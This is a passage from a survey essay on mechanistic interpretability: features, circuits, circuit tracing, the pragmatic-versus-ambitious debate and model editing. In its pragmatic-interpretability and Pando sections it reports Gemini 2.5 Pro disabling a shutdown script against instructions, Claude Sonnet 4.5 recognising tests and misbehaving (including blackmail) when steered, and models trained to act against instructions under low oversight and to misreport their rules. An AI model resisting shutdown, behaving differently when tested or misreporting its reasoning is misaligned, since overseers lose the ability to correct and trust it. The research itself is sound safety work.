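2. The same kinds of circuit recur across tasks and models.
3. Accounts of the parts combine into an account of the whole.
4. The methods for finding and checking circuits work on large models.

Small circuits could be worth studying even if this argument fails. All four premises are needed only for the claim that small circuits are actual parts of large models, as an adder is part of a processor. A small circuit might instead give researchers a method they can use elsewhere, or prove that training can produce mechanisms people understand.

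### Dividing a model into parts

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network, and some are easy to understand. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, examined a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves in different orientations, and concluded that any second function these neurons have must be rare. Other neurons seemed much harder to understand. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the original circuits project.

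Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to get round the problem with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training penalises both the error in x and the total activity, so most f values are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues extracted more than 4,000 features from an MLP block with 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences and legal language. The same technique found curve detectors in InceptionV1 for orientations that no single neuron seemed to cover, and it split some neurons with several meanings.

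Readable features are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality measures, including scores for automatically written explanations, were about as good as for trained models. Features may therefore be readable partly because of structure in the text, which even an untrained network preserves.

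A neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition either, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a layer has two features, a and b, and two neurons with activations a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, although two neurons are enough to represent the features separately. Half the sum of the activations is a and half the difference is b, so the features are simple and look mixed only when neurons are the units of analysis.

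Even a catalogue of genuine features might not describe the whole model. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticises the view that every computation consists of explicit, readable features acting on one another, and that a large enough catalogue of them would therefore be complete. It uses a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a chess program may reliably bring its queen out early because of how its rules interact, although no part of it represents a rule to do so. Someone with a full list of what the parts represent might not see this tendency in the list, but could discover it by running the program.

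### One neuron, one main meaning

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that he and his former colleagues misread the evidence for superposition. When he looked again at the cat-and-car neuron, he saw that it responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

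*I Can See Everything* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the essay at length. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to mix the letters "pr" with strings of code and Bengali text, but when Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

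The figures that spread most widely came from three different counts.

| Count | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: neurons whose activity an automatically written explanation predicted well | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| 2026: neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | GPT-2 XL | About 70% |
| 2026: neuron "poles" with one main job | Qwen3-32B | About 90%, with about 7% more having two related jobs |

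A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Only 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variation. A neuron can have one main meaning and still score far lower, for example if its weaker activations follow no pattern anyone can describe. With 500 neurons, chance could move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points, so the doubt is about what the figure measures.

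Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still have more than one meaning. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, with a technical paper to follow. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars.

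The V-shape account has some support, because it covers objects that nobody would have expected from "cats and cars" and explains why rounded shapes suppress the neuron. The general claim is harder to assess, because an ingenious person can find a theme that links almost any two things. For example, "do it yourself" belongs with "iy" only if one already knows the neuron's history. One useful control would be to combine the activity of two unrelated neurons into an artificial one and see whether the same analysts report a single meaning for it too. Another would be to write down each meaning before testing it on new text, at both weak and strong activations.

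Separate evidence also favours neurons as units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made from sparse-autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits from input to output. This result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about what a neuron means, but it also doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a circuit can have few neurons that are each hard to interpret. The premise about parts has more support than it did in 2023, when many researchers had given up on neurons, but the evidence mainly shows that people can often say what activates a part, which leaves open what the part contributes to the output.

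### Circuits that recur

The best example of a recurring circuit is the two-step copying mechanism involving induction heads. Suppose a story mentions "Professor Okonkwo" and later reaches "Professor" again. A head in an earlier layer has marked "Okonkwo" as following "Professor", so the induction head can attend to "Okonkwo" and raise its logit. This works even for a name that never appeared in training, because it depends only on the repetition.

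Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022), identifying them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts later in a text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start.

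One-layer models, which can't build the two-step circuit, did not show the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models showed the jump too. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating induction heads removed most of the in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for the larger models was only a correlation in time.

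Later work suggests that induction heads matter less in larger models than the original account implied. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. When a model had to learn a task from a few examples, ablating function-vector heads generally hurt performance more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Induction heads recur very widely, but many function-vector heads began as induction heads, so a head's role may change during training.

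Circuits can also recur within one model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a task in which the prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. The model was good at IOI but got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, apparently because the heads that steer it away from the wrong name in IOI were not steering it away from the wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues intervened on four middle-layer heads to make the colour circuit work more like the IOI circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

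This is one of the most convincing uses of a small circuit, because the researchers used what they knew about one task to repair the model's performance on another. But it also makes it harder to treat circuits as separate parts. Some heads serve several tasks, which helps explain why ablating one task's circuit so often damages performance on others. The same heads also contributed much less in one task than in the other, so a description taken from IOI would have been wrong about what they normally do with colours.

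In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities to do these tasks, and the types of head that support them, appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A researcher who finds Name Movers in one checkpoint therefore has good reason to look for them in the next, though they may be different heads.

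Small networks trained on modular addition don't always learn the same algorithm. Some use the "clock" algorithm and others use "pizza", although later researchers described both as versions of one method. How universal circuits appear therefore depends on how abstractly people describe them. There is good evidence that the pattern "one head marks the previous token and another uses the mark" recurs across models, but the particular heads and edges mostly differ. Researchers can therefore reuse the description of a circuit but have to locate it again in each model.

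### From parts to the whole

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that the bottom-up approach rests on a misunderstanding of what neural networks are. They compare large models to complex systems such as brains and the weather, in which many interacting parts produce patterns that are hard to see in any single part. They doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte of weights into an account short enough for a person to grasp, and they point to many interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. They prefer to start with patterns across many neurons. One such approach, representation engineering, compares a model's activations on contrasting prompts to find a direction linked to a trait such as honesty, then uses that direction to monitor or change the model's behaviour.

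Nanda's doubt about Cammarata's essay is a small version of this objection. In a fanciful example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Labeling each neuron separately would not reveal what the combination does. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a mechanism may involve far more than two neurons.

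Defenders of circuits can accept that large models are complex systems and still dispute the conclusion. Forecasters do predict the weather from its parts, by using computers to apply the physics of fluids to millions of small volumes of air. A list of what each volume does would not help a person understand a storm, so meteorologists also use intermediate ideas such as fronts and pressure systems, which they can relate to the underlying physics. Defenders hope to find a hierarchy of accurate summaries for language models, like the one that makes the MOS 6502 processor understandable. The complexity of the weather doesn't rule out such a hierarchy in large models, though nobody has shown that one exists.

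Cammarata replies more specifically, comparing interpretability to a crossword, in which every answer constrains the ones that cross it. On this view, interactions between parts make the work easier, and understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. Méloux and colleagues found that training tiny networks on several tasks at once left fewer explanations that fitted, as the analogy predicts, but many remained. A wrong explanation may also stay consistent with related ones for a long time, as a wrong crossword answer can.

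Researchers have successfully combined accounts of parts in a few cases. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, researchers inserted a small model with a verified addition algorithm into a larger, untrained model, then trained the combined model on addition and subtraction. The combined model used the addition circuits extensively for both tasks, which made it easier to verify. But the researchers had deliberately included a part they already understood, and arithmetic has exact rules for how its steps fit together.

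*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a combination of steps that nobody designed. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas, which together with features for naming a capital lead to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento", so the two steps combine as the study describes, at least on this prompt. Such results support the claim that small parts combine over a few steps within one behaviour, but they are far from an account of which behaviours the model has.

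### Tracing circuits in large models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran the first serious test of circuit methods on a large language model. They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model from 2022, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and related techniques still worked at this scale, and the researchers identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks that strongly affected the answer. Some of the heads attended to the letter of the correct option and copied it.

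To find out how these heads identify the right letter, the researchers compressed the heads' queries and keys into a few dimensions, without reducing performance on the original questions. The compressed signals seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item". But when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels, list position explained only part of what the heads did. The methods had traced a behaviour to specific parts of a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but the interpretation of those parts held for a narrower range of prompts than the behaviour did.

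Later work at scale has mostly used features in place of whole components. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe the main method in *Circuit Tracing*. It produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on one prompt:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features that imitate the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
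2. Replace the MLP blocks with these features. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model.
4. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce.
5. Calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of each later one, and remove the weakest features and connections.

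Holding the attention weights fixed makes the calculation manageable, because each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and token vectors. The error terms make the adjusted model match the original exactly on that prompt. They would do this for any set of features, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. If the features supply 8 units of an output of 10, the error term supplies the other 2, and the graph doesn't show how the original model computes those 2. Without such corrections, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same top token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

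Researchers therefore test a graph by changing features in the original model, as in the swap of Texas for California. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen compares this to studying a mouse by looking for parts that become active and then switching them off. He says one surprise is how often a model computes what will come several tokens later, even though it produces only one token at a time.

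The Anthropic researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those, the graphs covered only a small part of the mechanism, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. The graphs also treat attention weights as fixed, which is another serious limitation. In IOI, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, so such a graph would leave out the central step. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers published an extension that also traces attention scores back to features.

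It is hard to quantify how much of a large model remains unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to *Media Monitor*. There is no agreed unit for such a percentage, so it is better taken as an expert's impression than as a measurement. Olah has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

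Cammarata, by contrast, says in his essay that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that Goodfire has found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. If the technical paper supports this, the parts of larger models would be easier to label, although there would also be many more interactions among them.

### Training models to have small circuits

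Another response is to train models that are easier to analyze. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder for a computation to spread over the whole network.

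They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well with the rest mean-ablated. Among models of similar general ability, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the output. A person can follow every step, and the description stays close to the individual weights.

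Researchers used a circuit for nested lists to make a testable prediction. The model works out how many brackets are open by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so a long enough list should make the model underestimate the depth and close too few brackets, and it did. A true circuit explanation is supposed to provide this kind of knowledge about untested inputs, and here it came from a model that had learned its method from ordinary code.

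Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to train a leading model this way. They suggest using small sparse models to learn which mechanisms are common. In preliminary experiments, they also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of an ordinary model and a sparse one, so that changing a readable feature in the sparse model produces a matching change in the ordinary one. But a bridge is also learned, and could add structure that the ordinary model lacks. The small circuits were also found in sparse models, and training under such a severe restriction may favour methods that an ordinary model wouldn't use.

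### Part, method or proof of possibility

The evidence is strongest for the claim that some trained networks contain mechanisms people can understand. The networks that do modular addition are examples from an artificial task, and the circuits for quotation marks and nested lists are examples from real code. These examples don't show how common such mechanisms are, because researchers choose tasks that they expect to have simple solutions. Better evidence on this is that Anthropic's researchers found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although that figure also depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying.

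Small circuits have also been a good source of methods for studying large models. Activation patching worked on Chinchilla, and researchers test an attribution graph in Claude with the same kind of intervention that Wang and colleagues used in GPT-2 small. But in large models, researchers lack the checks that made the results in small networks so trustworthy. They can't run a language model on every input, and compact proofs have so far covered only small mathematical tasks.

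Much less evidence supports treating small circuits as parts that researchers can collect and assemble. Induction heads come closest, since the same two-step design appears in many models. Merullo and colleagues' repair also shows that knowledge of a circuit can be useful beyond its own task. But their work shows that a head's contribution can change with the task, and training can turn an induction head into something else. To explain a new model using a known circuit, researchers have to find the circuit there, retest what it does, and work out which other parts change its effect.

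## Whether understanding must prove useful

Finding a circuit, checking it and locating it again in each new model takes a lot of work, so some researchers ask what people can do with the result. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by its actionability, meaning how far its findings lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. They still see a place for exploratory research, but want actionability to be a core objective.

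Usefulness is a reasonable basis for deciding which research to support, but it can fail as a test of whether an explanation is true. People can change a model's behaviour using a false explanation of it, and a true explanation may not show them how to change anything.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They want to help make artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) go well, and progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders left errors that seemed persistent, self-repair made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and most techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and the use of software tools. Meanwhile, models had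 begun to show behaviours that safety researchers could previously only theorise about. The team still considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several, but wants researchers to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

A project in this style starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help with AGI, such as stopping future models from acting differently when people test them. The researchers then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal, such as suppressing the behaviour in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. Optimising too hard for the proxy task can defeat its purpose. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

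Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations). They think interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards elaborate techniques, and that quick methods give more insight for the time spent. They support this with three cases.

The first concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing safety tests but had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about a test and one about real use, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts.

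The 8% is hard to interpret because subtracting a direction might cause misbehaviour as well as reveal it. Nanda and colleagues call such side effects a core difficulty. They also report that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested. The intervention was useful, but nobody knows exactly which internal change produced the effect.

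Sparse autoencoders are the second case. The team spent much of 2024 on them and learned little from measuring how well they reconstructed activations, but more from testing them on tasks. For example, the team predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the technique is good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but does worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want.

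In the third case, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This is a good result for a method that doesn't involve looking inside the model. But a firmer order might also overcome a weak tendency to resist shutdown, so the model's compliance doesn't establish why it had resisted.

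### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. One is that researchers can use a mechanism to decide between hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, for example whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer can print out a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to watch the program run and discover several mistaken assumptions at once.

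His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If people know why a safety method works, they have a better idea of which changes would break it. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until the fault disappears doesn't know which changes would break the fix.

Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, using causal scrubbing or a successor to it. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures available, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. As evidence of progress, he compares the IOI circuit's two dozen heads with circuits of about six neurons and attention channels for behaviours of similar complexity. He concedes the comparison is awkward, because his team trained new models to be simple while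 Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

One reader, replying to the essay, doubts that full understanding is possible, because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. The reader adds that if "full understanding" means only better-supported answers, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one.

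The argument that understanding carries over to new models is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly. Tigges and colleagues' study of Pythia gives it some support, because the same algorithms persisted while individual heads changed roles. But the Pythia models all share one architecture, and Gao's argument is about systems that may not resemble today's.

### What a baseline selects for

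Comparing a method with simpler alternatives, called baselines, shows whether it is worth the extra effort. In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that such comparisons can favor the wrong research. He distinguishes two ways to score research, by whether it reveals something real about a model and by whether it improves a chosen measure. Methods that study internals take more time and resources than prompting, but pragmatic researchers judge both by the same results, so the methods that survive are those that perform well, whether or not they explain anything.

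This objection is strong against proxy tasks that reward only control, but weaker against the position of Nanda and colleagues, who allow a proxy task to consist of a falsifiable prediction drawn from a hypothesis. For example, an explanation of an addition circuit could pass if researchers used it to predict correctly which sums the model gets wrong. Yogesh's worry still applies in practice, because it is easier to report a higher score than a better explanation.

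Critics of both camps complain that the field has no agreed goal. Interpretability might aim for readable accounts of a model, a scientific theory, better performance, or a way to trace faults and repair them without causing new ones. A method could succeed at one and fail at another. Gao's comparison with a debugger shows that the ambitious side also expects understanding to be useful, though later and in ways that are harder to specify in advance.

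### Edits that work in the wrong place

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, restored the original MLP activations in five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.

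They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured its success by

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on average tracing results, and its average editing score there was 99%. But facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

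ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The results for other methods are therefore more convincing. Across four editing methods and five versions of the editing problem, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The versions included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a noisy input, the last of which closely resembles tracing.

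Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where information is carried, while editing shows where a change is effective, so they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer might override what the others contribute. A successful edit would then be poor evidence that the fact had been stored in that layer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 heads and made the model more truthful by adding a direction to each. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets of 16 often did as well as the chosen 16, which about matched tuning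 the heads' output weights throughout the model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were as effective as the full tuning, none of which had high probing accuracy.

Training an edit can create an effect that the edit would not otherwise have. On one benchmark, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), directions found by distributed alignment search typically had two to three times the effect of replacing the whole state. Similar caution applies when an intervention repairs a fault. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), inserting a working internal state restored a missing ability in 19 of 30 cases in one model. The paper treats this as evidence of what the intervention can do, not of how the failure arose.

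Other recent studies suggest that the link between location and editing depends on the model and the method:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across layers. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another, although three ways of locating facts agreed closely in both.
- *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) examined unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Researchers could accurately identify the site they had planted, but this didn't predict which intervention would work better.
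- *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that localisation added little to forecasts of how a steering intervention would behave. A weak trial of the intervention gave much better forecasts.
- *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found no cheap measurement that showed before training whether localised editing would beat imitation.

### Signals that give no handle

People can also understand something without being able to control it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but can't prevent one. Similarly, a correct explanation of a network's error might show that the components behind it also support many correct answers, so that no simple change would fix the error without damaging those answers.

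Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for such a gap in medical triage. They gave 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, to two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that users can adjust. Qwen recognised only 65 of the hazardous cases, but a probe of its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards by intervening on the models' internals.

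| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering from missed towards detected hazards, Qwen, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

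Only the strongest steering corrected clearly more cases than it spoiled, and it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 1, steering along a random direction corrected seven cases, while steering along the chosen direction corrected five.

The probe's score may exaggerate how much hazard information Qwen encodes. Doctors wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half came from real patient messages and were mostly harmless. A classifier that recognised only the source of a case would score about 83%. The probe did better but, like any probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the information. The null result for sparse features is also hard to interpret, because random features changed nothing either and the intervention may have been too weak. The study is good evidence that a signal which can be read from a model may not offer a way to change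 the model's behaviour, but it didn't test a verified circuit. Merullo and colleagues' repair of the colour task shows that a circuit can sometimes offer a way to do so.

### Predicting unseen decisions

Barez and colleagues ask when mechanistic analysis is necessary and when simpler methods are enough. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando*, using a task closer to understanding than steering is. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For instance, a model might act against its instructions only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

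The researchers trained some models to explain the rule they actually used, some to give a false rule based on other fields, and some to give no explanation. A separate AI system was given ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. When the models explained their rule truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

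The design guards against giving a tool credit for information that anyone could get by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond what the predictor already has from the example decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most ten percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't improve predictions, even if its account of the model is true.

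The weak result for circuit tracing counts against the claim that current tools help people predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that circuits can't help with this. The predictor received automated output from ten inputs and could not run further experiments. The tools also relied on features learned from the original model, which might miss what the extra training added.

### What success says about truth

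How far a result supports an account depends on how likely the result would be if the account were false:

evidence ratio = P(result if the account is true) / P(result if the account is false)

A likelihood ratio of 1 provides no evidence. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, trained edits often worked at random sets of 16 heads, so success at a chosen set has a ratio close to 1. Success at a single head is slightly more informative. Edits worked at 5 of 24 random heads (21%), so success at one head named in advance has a ratio of at most about 5. If a researcher tries many heads and reports the one that worked, the success no longer provides even this much evidence.

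Control often has a low ratio because there are many ways to push a model towards an answer, including through pathways it doesn't normally use. A novel prediction can have a much higher one. In 1818, Siméon Denis Poisson pointed out that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre if Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light was right. He meant this as an objection, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Nobody had designed the theory to produce this result, and the rival particle theory gave no reason to expect it.

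A prediction about a model deserves similar weight if it follows from the proposed mechanism and would be surprising otherwise. A good example is the prediction that weight-sparse models would close too few brackets in long lists. The direction of the error and the reason for it both came from the circuit, though anyone might guess that long lists cause errors.

Predictions can also succeed without a correct explanation. *Predictive Memory Localization* used weak trials to forecast the effects of stronger interventions, without explaining those effects. Baselines therefore help test whether an explanation is true, as well as whether it is useful. If someone who has never seen the circuit can make the same prediction from behaviour alone, its success is weak evidence for the circuit explanation. Even a surprising success doesn't confirm every part of an account. Fresnel's theory of light made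 a surprising prediction that proved correct, but he also thought that light waves travelled through an aether, which doesn't exist.
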